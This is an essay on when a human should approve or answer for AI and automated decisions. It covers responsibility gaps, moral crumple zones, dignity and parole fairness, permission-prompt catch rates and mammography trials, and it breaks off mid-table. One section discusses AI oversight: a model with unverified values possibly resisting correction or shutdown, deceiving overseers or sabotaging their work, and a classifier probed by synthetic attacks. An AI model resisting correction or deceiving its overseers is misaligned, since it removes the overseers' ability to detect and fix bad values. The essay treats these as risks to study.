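Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the dead. He holds that enemies' lives are worth enough that someone should accept responsibility for taking them, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who did so and why. The third premise is more doubtful. He concedes that if "autonomous" means only "unpredictable", the weapon resembles long-range artillery, and the officer who orders its use accepts the risk that shells will land off target. The responsibility gap therefore arises only for machines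 that choose their targets in some stronger sense. A later reply, *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, rejects the argument and denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle. An office agent that sometimes misreads a request seems closer to the artillery, so whoever deploys it can often answer for the risk.

Sparrow accepts that requiring human approval for each use of lethal force would avoid the problem for a while. He expects armies to abandon it, because battles will move faster than people can decide and enemies will attack the communication links. Approval may also move the problem rather than solve it. If a pilot fires at an icon that a program has wrongly marked as hostile, it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible. The same question arises when a user approves a command by relying on a permission prompt's short description of it.

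### Many hands

In the problem of "many hands", several people may qualify for blame but outsiders cannot tell which, whereas in a responsibility gap nobody qualifies. Helen Nissenbaum, who co-wrote *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, described the "many hands" problem in 1996. She found it in companies where no one person makes all the decisions about a product, in separate teams that write different parts of it, in programs that depend on other programs, and in hardware whose faults are hard to tell from software faults.

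Machine learning adds to the "many hands" that can contribute to a harm. Cooper and colleagues trace a model from the people who define the task and collect the data to those who choose, train, test and monitor it. Many developers also start from another company's model, which is itself the work of many people. If a coding agent deletes the wrong files, the fault may lie with the company that trained the model, the firm that built the tool around it, the department that set its permissions, or the user. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem, so the involvement of many people does not prove that nobody is at fault.

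Requiring approval adds another, highly visible person to the process. This makes it easier to find somebody to answer for a mishap, but not necessarily the right person. Nissenbaum observed that the most obvious immediate cause of a mishap is often not where the important decisions were made.

### Control without constant approval

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an account of "meaningful human control" with two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its situation. The tracing condition requires an outcome to be traceable to at least one person involved in the system's design or use. That person must understand what the system can do and recognise that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects.

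The agent that deletes branches from the server fails the tracking condition if its user cared about his colleagues' work and the agent deleted them anyway. An attentive user who refuses the command would restore the connection between what the system does and the reasons that matter, but a user who approves commands without reading them provides neither tracking nor tracing. A system can also meet both conditions without human approval at the moment of action. An emergency brake that stops a car for a pedestrian responds to the right reason without asking the driver, and engineers who know its limits can answer for it.

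The account therefore explains why mere presence isn't enough and allows control to come from design. It is less helpful in borderline cases, because both conditions are matters of degree. A user may understand commands that delete files but not commands that change network settings, and the two conditions don't specify how much understanding is enough.

### When it is fair to blame the reviewer

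Sarah Sterz and co-authors proposed more specific conditions in 2024, which Chiodo and colleagues summarise. An effective overseer needs an adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to stay attentive and act on their own judgment, the power to intervene effectively, and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight.

These are conditions for effective oversight, but the first three are also good conditions for fair blame. It is unfair to blame people for what they couldn't have known, were too exhausted to notice, or had no power to stop. Intentions are different, because a reviewer who approves a harmful command out of spite is a bad overseer but more blameworthy for it. Bad motives are an excuse only when someone else has distorted them, for example by paying reviewers for each request they clear or reprimanding those who cause delays.

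An employee who must approve 300 requests in an hour each day has 12 seconds for each. She has the power to refuse. Twelve seconds may be enough for her to understand a command that lists files, but not a 200-line script. She can hardly stay attentive through all 300, and if her manager counts cleared requests, her motives are under pressure too. For most of the difficult requests, she doesn't meet the conditions.

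She might still be to blame for an earlier choice. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel cannot control the car, but he could have stopped when he felt tired. By the same reasoning, a programmer who chooses to run five agents at once and approves whatever they ask can answer for that choice. An employee who was given the quota cannot, unless she had a real chance to object. If she had none, the person who set the quota is the better candidate for blame.

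### The moral crumple zone

The main objection to the accountability argument is that putting a human in the loop may place the blame on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, and so protects the system and its makers. Kroll observes that people often attribute accidents with autonomous systems to "human error" even when the human had little meaningful control. The usual example is the driver of an Uber test car who faced prosecution after a fatal collision.

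This is unfair to the reviewer and also harms others. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a faulty system may stay in use because a person has taken the blame. An article on AIhub adds that the people in the crumple zone also quietly make the corrections that prevent most failures, and that others credit the AI with the resulting reliability. If so, when reviewers do their job well, a company that looks only at finished work may conclude that it doesn't need them.

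*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of the phrase "human in the loop". It argues that the phrase, like "greenwashing", can make a product look good while hiding what the people involved do. The paper traces the image to robotic systems in which information travelled from sensors to a human controller and instructions travelled back. Most decision systems have no such return path, so the phrase reveals almost nothing about who can change what. The paper quotes the researcher Ben Green, who argues that oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm. Its argument is about language, and it doesn't count how many companies use the phrase this way. But it offers a practical way to check any such claim by asking who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening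 has any effect.

The two objections show that the last person to handle an AI system may be a poor choice to answer for it, and that a company has an interest in choosing that person anyway. They don't show that nobody should answer for the system.

### Organisations, named owners and records

One reply is to make the organisation that uses the system liable for the harm it causes. The victim then doesn't have to find a guilty individual, and the organisation has a financial reason to look for faults wherever they are. With many hands, several organisations may have contributed. Chiodo and colleagues draw on British cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, in which workers had breathed in fibres at several employers and couldn't show which exposure had made them ill. In 2006 the House of Lords divided liability according to exposure, so an employer responsible for half of a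 worker's exposure would owe half of the damages. (Parliament soon changed the rule for this disease and let victims claim the full amount from any one of the responsible employers.)

The principle that victims can be compensated even when the cause is uncertain applies well to AI, but the arithmetic does not, because an error produced jointly by a model, a tool and a badly written instruction has no equivalent of years of exposure. Liability also works only if companies cannot contract out of it. Nissenbaum complained in 1996 that software owners disclaimed responsibility in their terms of service, and Kroll notes that an organisation using such software may have no control over its behaviour and no claim against its maker.

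A second reply is to name an owner for each system, because a payment does not explain anything. Kroll suggests making the leaders of large development teams explicitly responsible, which would give them an incentive to prevent failures across the whole team. An owner with authority meets the conditions for fair blame better than the employee with 300 requests. She can choose the system, set the number of requests per reviewer, and withdraw the system if it performs badly. She won't know about each command, but she answers for the arrangement and not for single approvals. If she had the title but no budget, she would be a more senior crumple zone, blamed for failures she had little power to prevent.

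Both replies depend on records. Kroll requires that these accurately reflect what the system did, that nobody can alter them afterwards, and that outsiders can verify both. Even then, records achieve little if nobody reads or acts on them. Non-determinism makes records more important, because investigators cannot count on reproducing an agent's behaviour by running it again. In Kroll's example, the operator of a computerised lottery could secretly run the draw a million times and publish the result he likes best, which would look as random as any other. An AI agent's log must therefore contain the outputs it actually produced and the information it had at the time.

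A log of approvals is also poor evidence that anyone exercised judgment, though it is good evidence of who had authority. It may show that a user pressed yes at 14:03, but not whether he had read the request.

### Does answerability depend on reliability?

If a machine never failed, there would be no errors to assign blame or pay compensation for. But "never failed" could mean that the machine always follows its rules or that the rules themselves are right, a distinction Kroll draws. A program could apply a lending policy flawlessly to every applicant while the policy itself was unjust. Whoever adopted the policy would still have to defend it and be able to change it, and a clerk who approved each result would add nothing.

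Sparrow would require someone to be answerable even for a weapon that always hit its target. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, and his main objection to both is that they make decisions about life and death without being able to bear responsibility for them, not that they are unreliable. A child assassin might be a surer way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height. If Sparrow is right, better software cannot remove the need for someone to answer for what the weapon does. That doesn't mean this person must approve each shot, since an officer could answer for the order to attack, provided that the weapon does what the order means.

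A reviewer must be able to catch errors for some kinds of accountability but not others. She can pass on an explanation or sign a compensation cheque even if she could not have prevented the error. But it is fair to blame her only if she could have caught that particular error, whatever her average catch rate. A reviewer who catches only half of all errors may still be at fault for approving a command that would obviously delete the customer database, while one who catches 95% may be blameless for missing a deletion in a script that the prompt did not display.

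Catch rates can help tell these cases apart. If nine out of ten trained reviewers, working at the same pace with the same screen, would have stopped a command, the reviewer who let it through should explain why, but if nine out of ten would have missed it, the explanation should come from the people who designed the review. An employer who wants to hold reviewers to account should therefore be able to produce these figures. An employer who has never measured them has a weak case for calling a missed error negligence.

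## The arguments from values: decisions that people should make

Catch rates can help establish whether a reviewer is worth her salary and whether it is fair to blame her, but not whether a person should be making the decision at all. We can isolate that question by imagining a machine that decides as accurately as the best human panel. One copy decides which prisoners get parole, another rules on claims for unemployment benefit, and another selects targets in a war. The machine's mistakes are no more frequent or serious than the panel's, and adding a reviewer would not reduce them. A named official with a budget answers for each copy, explains its decisions and compensates the people it has wronged. The operational ground then gives no reason to involve a person in each decision, and the requirements of the accountability ground are met. What, if anything, would be lost by letting the machine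 decide alone?

The benefits example resembles a real plan in Nevada. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses the plan, in which software would read hearing transcripts and evidence and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify an unemployment claim. The aim was to cut the work on a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would still review each recommendation and either sign or revise it.

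These decisions can be accurate only in part, because only some of the questions they settle have correct answers. Records show whether a claimant worked enough weeks. Whether a prisoner would commit another crime is also a matter of fact, though nobody can know it beforehand. But a parole decision also settles how much risk the public should bear for the sake of a prisoner's freedom, and a decision to attack settles how many civilian deaths a military aim is worth. No later event can prove those judgments right. The machine can match the panel's accuracy on the facts, but on the value judgments it can only agree or disagree with the panel.

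### Dignity

In a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked what would follow if autonomous weapons obeyed the laws of war and saved lives on balance. He argued that if it is inherently wrong for a machine to decide whom to kill, no degree of technical skill can justify it. Part of his case was that machines have no morality and cannot die. The philosopher Peter Asaro had argued in 2012 that states and soldiers have a duty not to give a machine the authority to kill unless a human has judged, in each case, that the killing is legitimate.

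The argument from dignity can be put in three steps:

1. A decision to take someone's life or liberty respects that person only if whoever makes it grasps what the person stands to lose.
2. A machine, however accurate, does not grasp this.
3. So a machine that makes such a decision alone wrongs the person, even when the decision is correct.

Holding an official accountable for the weapon does not resolve the objection, because she never considered the particular man it killed. The argument is strongest for decisions about targeting and parole. It applies less clearly to decisions about benefits, although someone who loses an income for months may also lose a home.

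In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the law professor Aziz Huq (2020) disputes the link between dignity and human deciders. He points out that in mass systems such as welfare and criminal justice, the human may be a powerful stranger who exposes people's flaws in public, ranks them in a hurry and may also dislike them. An impersonal machine spares people this treatment, and Huq thinks it may often be the more dignified option.

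This is a good objection to any claim that people always feel more respected by a human. It doesn't apply to Heyns's argument, which isn't about feelings, since the target of an air strike usually isn't aware of any decision. Huq's examples show that many human deciders fail the requirement in the first step, but they don't show that a machine meets it. They do show that the requirement is demanding. A parole board that spends four minutes on a file, or a referee who signs a drafted ruling after a glance, does very little of what it requires. Anyone who argues from dignity must therefore insist that the human give each case time and attention as well as a signature.

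The protection people should want also depends on which version of dignity they accept. *The right to human decision* distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a human, a right to opt out of machine decisions, and a rule that keeps machines out of certain decisions. If dignity depends on how the person feels, a right to opt out fits best, because a claimant who dreads a human hearing can choose the machine. If a machine's decision wrongs people whatever they feel, their consent doesn't remove the wrong. Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026) take this second view in *Personal Data as a Human Right* and propose limits on high-stakes automation that nominal consent could not lift.

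### Role reversal and mercy

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, the American law professors Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) concede that people can still catch disastrous errors that machines miss, but they expect this defence of human judgment to weaken over time. They base a more lasting defence on democratic equality. In a democracy, they argue, whoever judges should also be open to judgment, so that judge and judged could in some meaningful sense change places. A juror who convicts a neighbour, for example, knows that a jury could one day try her. They call this a "there but for the grace of god" dynamic, and they say that the law will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. A machine that decides parole fails this test, however accurate it is, because it cannot be sent to prison itself.

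Human decision-makers pass this test to very different degrees. A benefits officer can lose her job and need benefits herself, but a judge is unlikely ever to be tried for sleeping in a doorway. A drone pilot thousands of miles from the battlefield is hardly exposed to the enemy's targeting decisions, so anyone who objects to the targeting machine on this ground should also have doubts about the pilot.

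Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) raises a deeper difficulty in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*. Role reversal is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and those ends might be achievable in another way when the judge is a machine. One such end might be to prevent a ruling group from imposing on others what its members would never suffer. The people who adopt the parole machine could be subject to it themselves, just as legislators are subject to the criminal laws they pass. Nobody could then use the machine to rule over others without being exposed to its decisions, even though the machine itself would still be invulnerable.

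*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) bases its defence of role reversal on mercy. It argues that role reversal makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (UConn School of Law, 2026), a report on a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, makes the weaker claim that mercy will be far harder to automate than justice. Justice concerns what people deserve, while mercy is by definition undeserved, and legal rules cannot fully explain it.

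Programmers could make a parole machine release, at random, one in a hundred of the prisoners it would otherwise refuse, or they could train it on past pardons. The released prisoners would be just as free, but whether they had received mercy depends on what mercy is. A machine can produce mercy if mercy is an outcome, but not if mercy is an act by someone who could have insisted on the penalty and the machine merely computes a result. That second definition excludes such a machine from the start, so Henderson and Brennan-Marquez need a further reason why the act matters when the outcome is the same. The most plausible reason is that the act expresses something between two people. A soldier who spares an enemy he could lawfully shoot recognises him as a fellow human being, whereas a random release involves no such recognition.

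Huq considers mercy a poor basis for a right to a human decision, because nobody is entitled to mercy. That is a reason to reject a prisoner's demand for mercy, but it doesn't settle how to design the institution that decides the case. Nobody has a right to a pardon either, but a country that abolished pardons might lose something valuable.

A more practical worry is that people with the discretion to be merciful can also be harsh, or favour people like themselves. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm, no longer bound judges. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. One could limit the danger by letting a person overrule the machine only to release a prisoner, never to detain one. This would prevent the person from being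 harsher than the machine, but they could still favour some prisoners over others.

### Who has the authority to choose

Suppose the parole machine estimates that a prisoner has a 15% chance of committing a violent crime if released. The estimate may be excellent, but it doesn't settle whether to release him. A simple rule would be to refuse parole when

p·H > D,

where p is the chance of a crime, H is the harm the crime would do, and D is the harm of keeping him in prison. The rule refuses anyone whose risk is higher than D/H. Someone who thinks that a longer stay in prison is a tenth as bad as the crime will set the limit at 10% and refuse this prisoner. Someone who thinks it is a fifth as bad will set the limit at 20% and release him. The two may agree about every fact.

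According to the argument from legitimacy, such contested choices belong to people with the authority to make them, such as legislators, judges and juries. Even if a machine picked the best limit, it would have no standing to impose it, just as a foreign economist who writes a better budget than a parliament has no authority to enact it.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) discuss a similar choice in medicine in *Justifiability and AI*. They argue that when an algorithm allocates donated organs, one of the most relevant questions is whether the resulting distribution is morally acceptable, and that explaining how the model works cannot answer it. A fully transparent program could still give patients who drive red sports cars a lower chance of receiving an organ. They conclude that people can trust a reliable model that nobody understands, as long as it is justifiable, but they leave open whether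 a machine should ever supply the justification. If the argument from legitimacy is right, a machine might supply the reasons, but someone with authority would still have to adopt them.

The obvious objection is that people could make the choice once. A legislature could set the limit at 15%, and the machine could then apply it to every prisoner with nobody in the loop. Much of benefits law already has this form, because it lists the facts that count. Huq compares such rules to a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, which leaves nothing to weigh. He contrasts them with standards, such as a duty to drive reasonably, which leave some of the choice to whoever decides the case. But he argues that applying a standard to thousands of cases tends to produce sub-rules that cover almost everything, so a human reviewer would rarely add much.

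But if the machine develops these sub-rules itself, nobody with authority has chosen them. A legislature or a senior board, not a clerk who signs each ruling, would have to read them and decide whether to adopt them. Legitimacy is therefore mainly a reason for human control over the machine's policy. It is a reason to put a person in the loop for an individual decision only when the case raises a question that the policy leaves open. Such cases may be rare in benefits decisions, but they are common in war, because nobody can fix in advance how many civilian lives a particular bridge is worth.

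### Are people owed the most accurate decision?

Catherine Taylor of Arkansas was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil tells this story, and Huq uses it to argue against a right to a human decision, even though it makes such a right seem obvious.

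He examines four possible justifications: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the way the state ought to reach its decisions, and wider effects on society. He finds that none supports a general right. He argues that machines often make fewer errors than people at tasks both can do. He also points out that the state lawfully makes many decisions without giving reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case.

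Taylor's case illustrates the argument about taking part, since she had information that the program lacked. Huq replies that undeserving applicants, whom he calls Elizabeth Taylors, will appeal as well as Catherine Taylors, and that a human reviewer cannot easily tell them apart. Wealth and education may predict better than merit who appeals, and each undeserving applicant who succeeds may take a benefit from somebody who needs it. Correcting one applicant's decision may also leave the fault in the system, where it will harm the next applicant. Huq would rather repair the system, and he proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". A risk score is calibrated in the ordinary sense if about 15% of the people it rates at a 15% risk go on to offend. Huq's proposed right is broader, because it also covers due process, privacy and equality.

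The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up Huq's position as favoring a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. Huq does not quite claim that people are owed the most accurate decision available. He notes that even criminal law guarantees a process with an acceptable risk of error, not a correct verdict for each defendant.

In the thought experiment, the machine and the panel are equally accurate, so a right to the most accurate decision favours neither. Even a weak argument from dignity or mercy could then settle the choice. The choice is harder if the machine is somewhat more accurate. Suppose that, of every 100 prisoners who would have committed no crime, the machine wrongly refuses parole to 8 and the panel to 10. Keeping the panel would leave two more of them in prison so that a human can decide, and it would be hard to justify this to them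 as respect for prisoners. Heyns's position implies that if a decision to kill is inherently wrong for a machine to make, no number of extra human errors would justify handing it over. Most people who want a human to decide benefits claims would presumably hand those decisions over to prevent a much smaller number of errors.

People who have the authority to make a decision may still make it unwisely. In 2018, Huq recounts, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes. When people chose where to dig instead, they found defective pipes far less often. The residents may have had every right to a say in where the city dug, but some households with bad pipes probably waited longer as a result.

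Huq's case is limited to a legal right that individuals could assert against the state, and he would not use machines for "ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments". He does consider predictions for bail and sentencing suitable for machines, but the same decision can involve both a prediction and a moral judgment, as the 15% estimate shows. His exception may therefore cover more of criminal justice than he allows, unless people first set the limit and leave only the prediction to the machine.

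Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise the more general argument that machines should decide because human judgment is flawed. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which a comparison of human and machine flaws tends to leave out. Huq's evidence that people decide badly is a good reason to distrust human overrides of predictions, but it does not show who should set the limit.

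### Values that nobody can yet verify

Real AI systems do not come with the imaginary machine's guarantee of judging as well as the panel. Tests cannot cover every situation, and researchers cannot yet confidently determine a model's values from its internal workings.

In the constitution it published in January 2026 for Claude, its AI model, Anthropic reasons that because training is imperfect, a model may end up with harmful values or mistaken beliefs, possibly without being aware of it. People therefore need to be able to notice and correct the problem. During the current period of AI development, Anthropic wants Claude to prioritize not undermining this oversight above its broader ethical judgment. Claude may say that it considers something wrong and refuse to take part, but it should not deceive its overseers, sabotage their work or resist being shut down.

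This argument supports being able to stop, retrain or replace a system, but it doesn't require a person to approve every action. If the harm builds up slowly, it may be enough to have someone on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene. A targeting system is different, because its first bad decision may kill someone before anybody can react.

The people who do the correcting may have worse values than the machine. If the targeting machine refused to attack a hospital, a commander could have engineers retrain it until it complied. Anthropic accepts that a model that never resists oversight will fail to resist even when resisting would be right. Its justification is that people currently cannot distinguish a model that resists for good reasons from one that resists for bad ones, and that a mistake could do enormous harm. This justification is much weaker if the commander is accountable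 to nobody, because correction would then replace one set of unverified values with another.

### Is an unfair decision just another error?

An engineer might reply that a biased or unkind decision is an error like any other. If the parole machine is unfair to one group, or the benefits machine sends a cruel letter, it has failed to do what it should. Its makers should write fairness and kindness into the specification, then measure and reduce the failures. The values ground would then be part of the operational ground.

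This is often the right approach. Better records would have prevented the mistake about Catherine Taylor, and a company can test its letters for tone. But the approach needs a standard for what counts as an error, and with fairness, people often disagree about what that standard should be. In the following invented example, the machine decides the parole cases of 100 prisoners from each of two groups.

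| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit a crime if released | 50 | 20 |
| Would not | 50 | 80 |
| Refused correctly | 40 | 16 |
| Refused wrongly | 10 | 4 |
| Share of refusals that are wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Share of harmless prisoners refused | 20% | 5% |

The same share of the machine's refusals is wrong in both groups, which seems fair. But a harmless prisoner in group A is four times as likely to be refused as one in group B. Refusing 12 more harmless prisoners in group B would remove that difference, but half of the refusals in group B would then be wrong. With these groups, the machine could equalise both figures only by refusing a much smaller share of the dangerous prisoners in group A than in group B, or by making no wrong refusals at all. Huq describes the same conflict in bail decisions and calls it a problem of equity, not accuracy. Somebody has to choose which inequality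 counts as the error, so the argument from legitimacy still holds.

The argument from dignity would also hold if machines improved, but for a different reason. Someone who thinks that no machine should decide to kill would object even if a person would have made the same decision. The objection is to a machine making the decision, so improving its output would not answer it. One could add "a person decided" to the specification and count every decision made by a machine as an error, but this would only rename the values ground, because a better machine would not reduce the number of such errors.

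Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue for role reversal, the idea that those who judge others should be open to judgment themselves, and they hold that sharing this risk matters in itself. If so, a machine judge is objectionable however carefully it decides, because it can't stand trial. But if role reversal matters only because judges who could stand trial decide more carefully, a machine that decides as carefully meets the objection.

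Caution about unverified values comes closest to an operational argument. Let q be the chance that a system has bad values, H the harm it would then do, and s the share of that harm that human correction would prevent. If its values are good, let v be the chance that people wrongly override it and K the resulting loss. Leaving aside the cost of the overseers, correction is worthwhile when

q·s·H > (1 − q)·v·K.

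This has the same form as the earlier calculation of when a review is worthwhile. Suppose H is 10,000 units of harm, K is 100, correction prevents half of the harm, and people wrongly override a good system 5% of the time. If q is 1%, correction prevents 50 units of harm, while wrongful overrides lose about 5. If better verification reduced q to 0.01%, correction would prevent only half a unit, and wrongful overrides would still lose about 5. The case for human control would then disappear, just as the operational case does once errors become rare enough.

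Nobody can estimate q the way they would estimate an error rate. Every copy of a model may share the same bad values, and these may affect its behaviour only in rare circumstances, so a million good decisions are weaker evidence than they seem. The calculation also depends on people knowing which values are bad. Where they disagree, as they do about parole, the overseers need the authority to decide as well as the power to correct the machine.

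## Experiments: what human reviewers catch and what people prefer

Whether a human check is worthwhile depends largely on its catch rate, which Anthropic has now measured for permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in an environment built for the purpose. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no harm.

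Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. An automatic classifier that can approve commands in the user's place blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic made it the default on several of its plans later that month.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been hasty readers from the start. Fatigue also can't be the whole explanation, because about five in six testers approved the command even when it appeared early. Some may not have read it, while others may have read it and trusted the agent, or decided that nothing in a test environment was worth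 protecting.

### What a person adds behind a classifier

A company that already uses the classifier needs to know how many of its misses a person would catch. The testers refused 6 commands that the classifier allowed and approved 800 that it blocked. The other figures in the table can be calculated from the totals.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
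| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the classifier's 116 misses, or about 5%, which raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6% with both. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. The commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people too, which gives little support to the idea that human reviewers have different blind spots from machines. With only six cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

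The review condition from the operational argument shows whether such a catch rate justifies the cost of review. In the same invented example, 2% of actions are wrong, a wrong action costs $1,000 and a review costs $2. Without a classifier, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of wrong actions saves $2.72 per action and costs about $2.20, including the cost of wrongful refusals, so review is narrowly worthwhile. Behind the classifier, only about 0.22% of actions are still wrong. A reviewer who catches 5% of those saves about 11 cents per action, far less than the cost, which is still about $2.20.

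The second review becomes worthwhile when the potential loss is very large. With the same figures, it breaks even when a wrong action costs about $19,000, and it gains about $9 per action when a wrong action costs $100,000. Deleting a company's customer database could easily cost more than that. The break-even figure is rough, since it ranges from about $50,000 at a catch rate of 2% to $9,000 at 11%. If dangerous commands are rarer, with one action in 10,000 wrong instead of one in 50, it rises to nearly $4 million. On the other hand, $2 is a lot to pay for a glance at a prompt. If the glance costs 10 cents and one action in 50 is wrong, the break-even figure falls to about $2,600.

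Where a mistake could be ruinous, though, a check that catches one in twenty of the remaining errors is a poor defence. A slower review by someone who knows the system would probably be a better use of the money. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

Anthropic ran this study on its own product, and it had an interest in showing that fewer interruptions are safe. The study doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands, which makes both catch rates harder to judge. Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it. Apollo built those attacks to find weaknesses, so the percentages are not miss rates for ordinary use.

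The testers' 13.6% is harder to apply to other settings. They weren't protecting their own work, and a developer whose files are at stake might read more carefully. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study doesn't cover cases like the branch deletion, where the harm depends on what the user meant. A person should have the greatest advantage over a classifier in those cases.

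### Radiologists and breast screening

Human reviewers look better in medical studies. A radiologist reading mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) has trained for the task and is doing nothing else at that moment, whereas a permission prompt interrupts a tester's other work.

The largest of these studies is MASAI, a Swedish trial whose final results appear in Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI program gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those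 scored 10.

The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one. It was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse. The upper end of the confidence interval was 18% worse, just within that limit. Screening with AI support found 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8% for standard screening, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer.

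Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it. With AI support, the radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, and screening detected 29% more cancers. Some of the extra cancers might never have made anyone ill, and finding those would raise the measured detection rate without helping the women.

MASAI is good evidence that radiologists and AI can work well together, but weaker evidence for keeping the radiologists. No group had its mammograms read by AI alone, so the trial cannot show what the radiologists added to the AI. It compared two ways of using radiologists, and the one that used them less did at least as well. If going from two readers to one halves the work, a 44% saving implies that nearly nine in ten mammograms had a single human reader. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography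 Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* quotes Jessie Gommers, the study's first author, as saying that it "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI". She is correct, but the trial isn't evidence against replacing them either.

Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a study published in March 2026 in which radiologists read only about a third of the mammograms, and no human read those the AI had classed as low-risk. The cancer detection rate rose by 15%, but the screening service also recalled nearly 15% more women for further tests.

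Whether a hospital could go further depends partly on how well the AI works there. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review of work published from 2015 to 2025, estimates that a program working alone gives a higher score to a woman with cancer than to a woman without it about 89% of the time. But in a new setting, the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 96%. The review concludes that nobody has yet produced the evidence to justify replacing the radiologist.

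### When people overrule the AI

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly what experts do with an AI's decisions. The researchers, several of whom work for Google, took past mammograms from about 45,600 women at two London screening centres and replaced the second of the two original readers with a program made by Google. At one centre, cases went to a pair of human readers for a final decision, called arbitration, when the first reader and the AI disagreed. At the other, every case that either of them had marked for recall went to arbitration. Because the women had been screened years earlier, the researchers knew who had later developed cancer, and the new decisions affected nobody's care.

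Before arbitration, a woman counted as recalled if either the first reader or the AI flagged her for recall, and 88.2% of the women without cancer were correctly cleared. Arbitration by the human pairs raised this to 96.8%, sparing roughly 3,900 women a needless recall. The pairs removed nearly three quarters of the false alarms, a far better result than the testers' 13.6%.

But they also cancelled about a quarter of the correct recalls, some 117 in all. In 93 of these cases the AI had been right to recall the woman. The original screening had found 13 of those 93 cancers, 28 came to light between screenings, and 52 were found at the next round. The researchers knew the location of the cancer in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of those the AI had failed to mark it correctly. In those 36 cases, a reader who looked where the AI pointed might reasonably have seen nothing wrong.

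Human arbitration thus avoided about 33 needless recalls for each cancer it missed. On these figures alone, it did more harm than good if a delayed diagnosis is judged more than 33 times as bad as a needless recall. A screening service also has to consider whether it could examine thousands of extra women. The final result was about as good as with two human readers, with 46% fewer initial readings but 53% more arbitrations.

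AI could also check human decisions. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a British study, GEMINI, in which human readers first made their decision without seeing the AI's result. If they cleared a woman whom the AI would have recalled, two or three senior readers looked at her mammogram again. This kept the first readers from simply following the AI, and the senior readers reviewed only the disagreements.

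### Who does better alone

The testers were much worse than the classifier at spotting dangerous commands, which may explain why they added so little to it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found this pattern across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared results using Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores. A g of 0.5 means that one group's average score was better by half that spread.

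People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). An experiment by Cabrera and co-authors illustrates both cases:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
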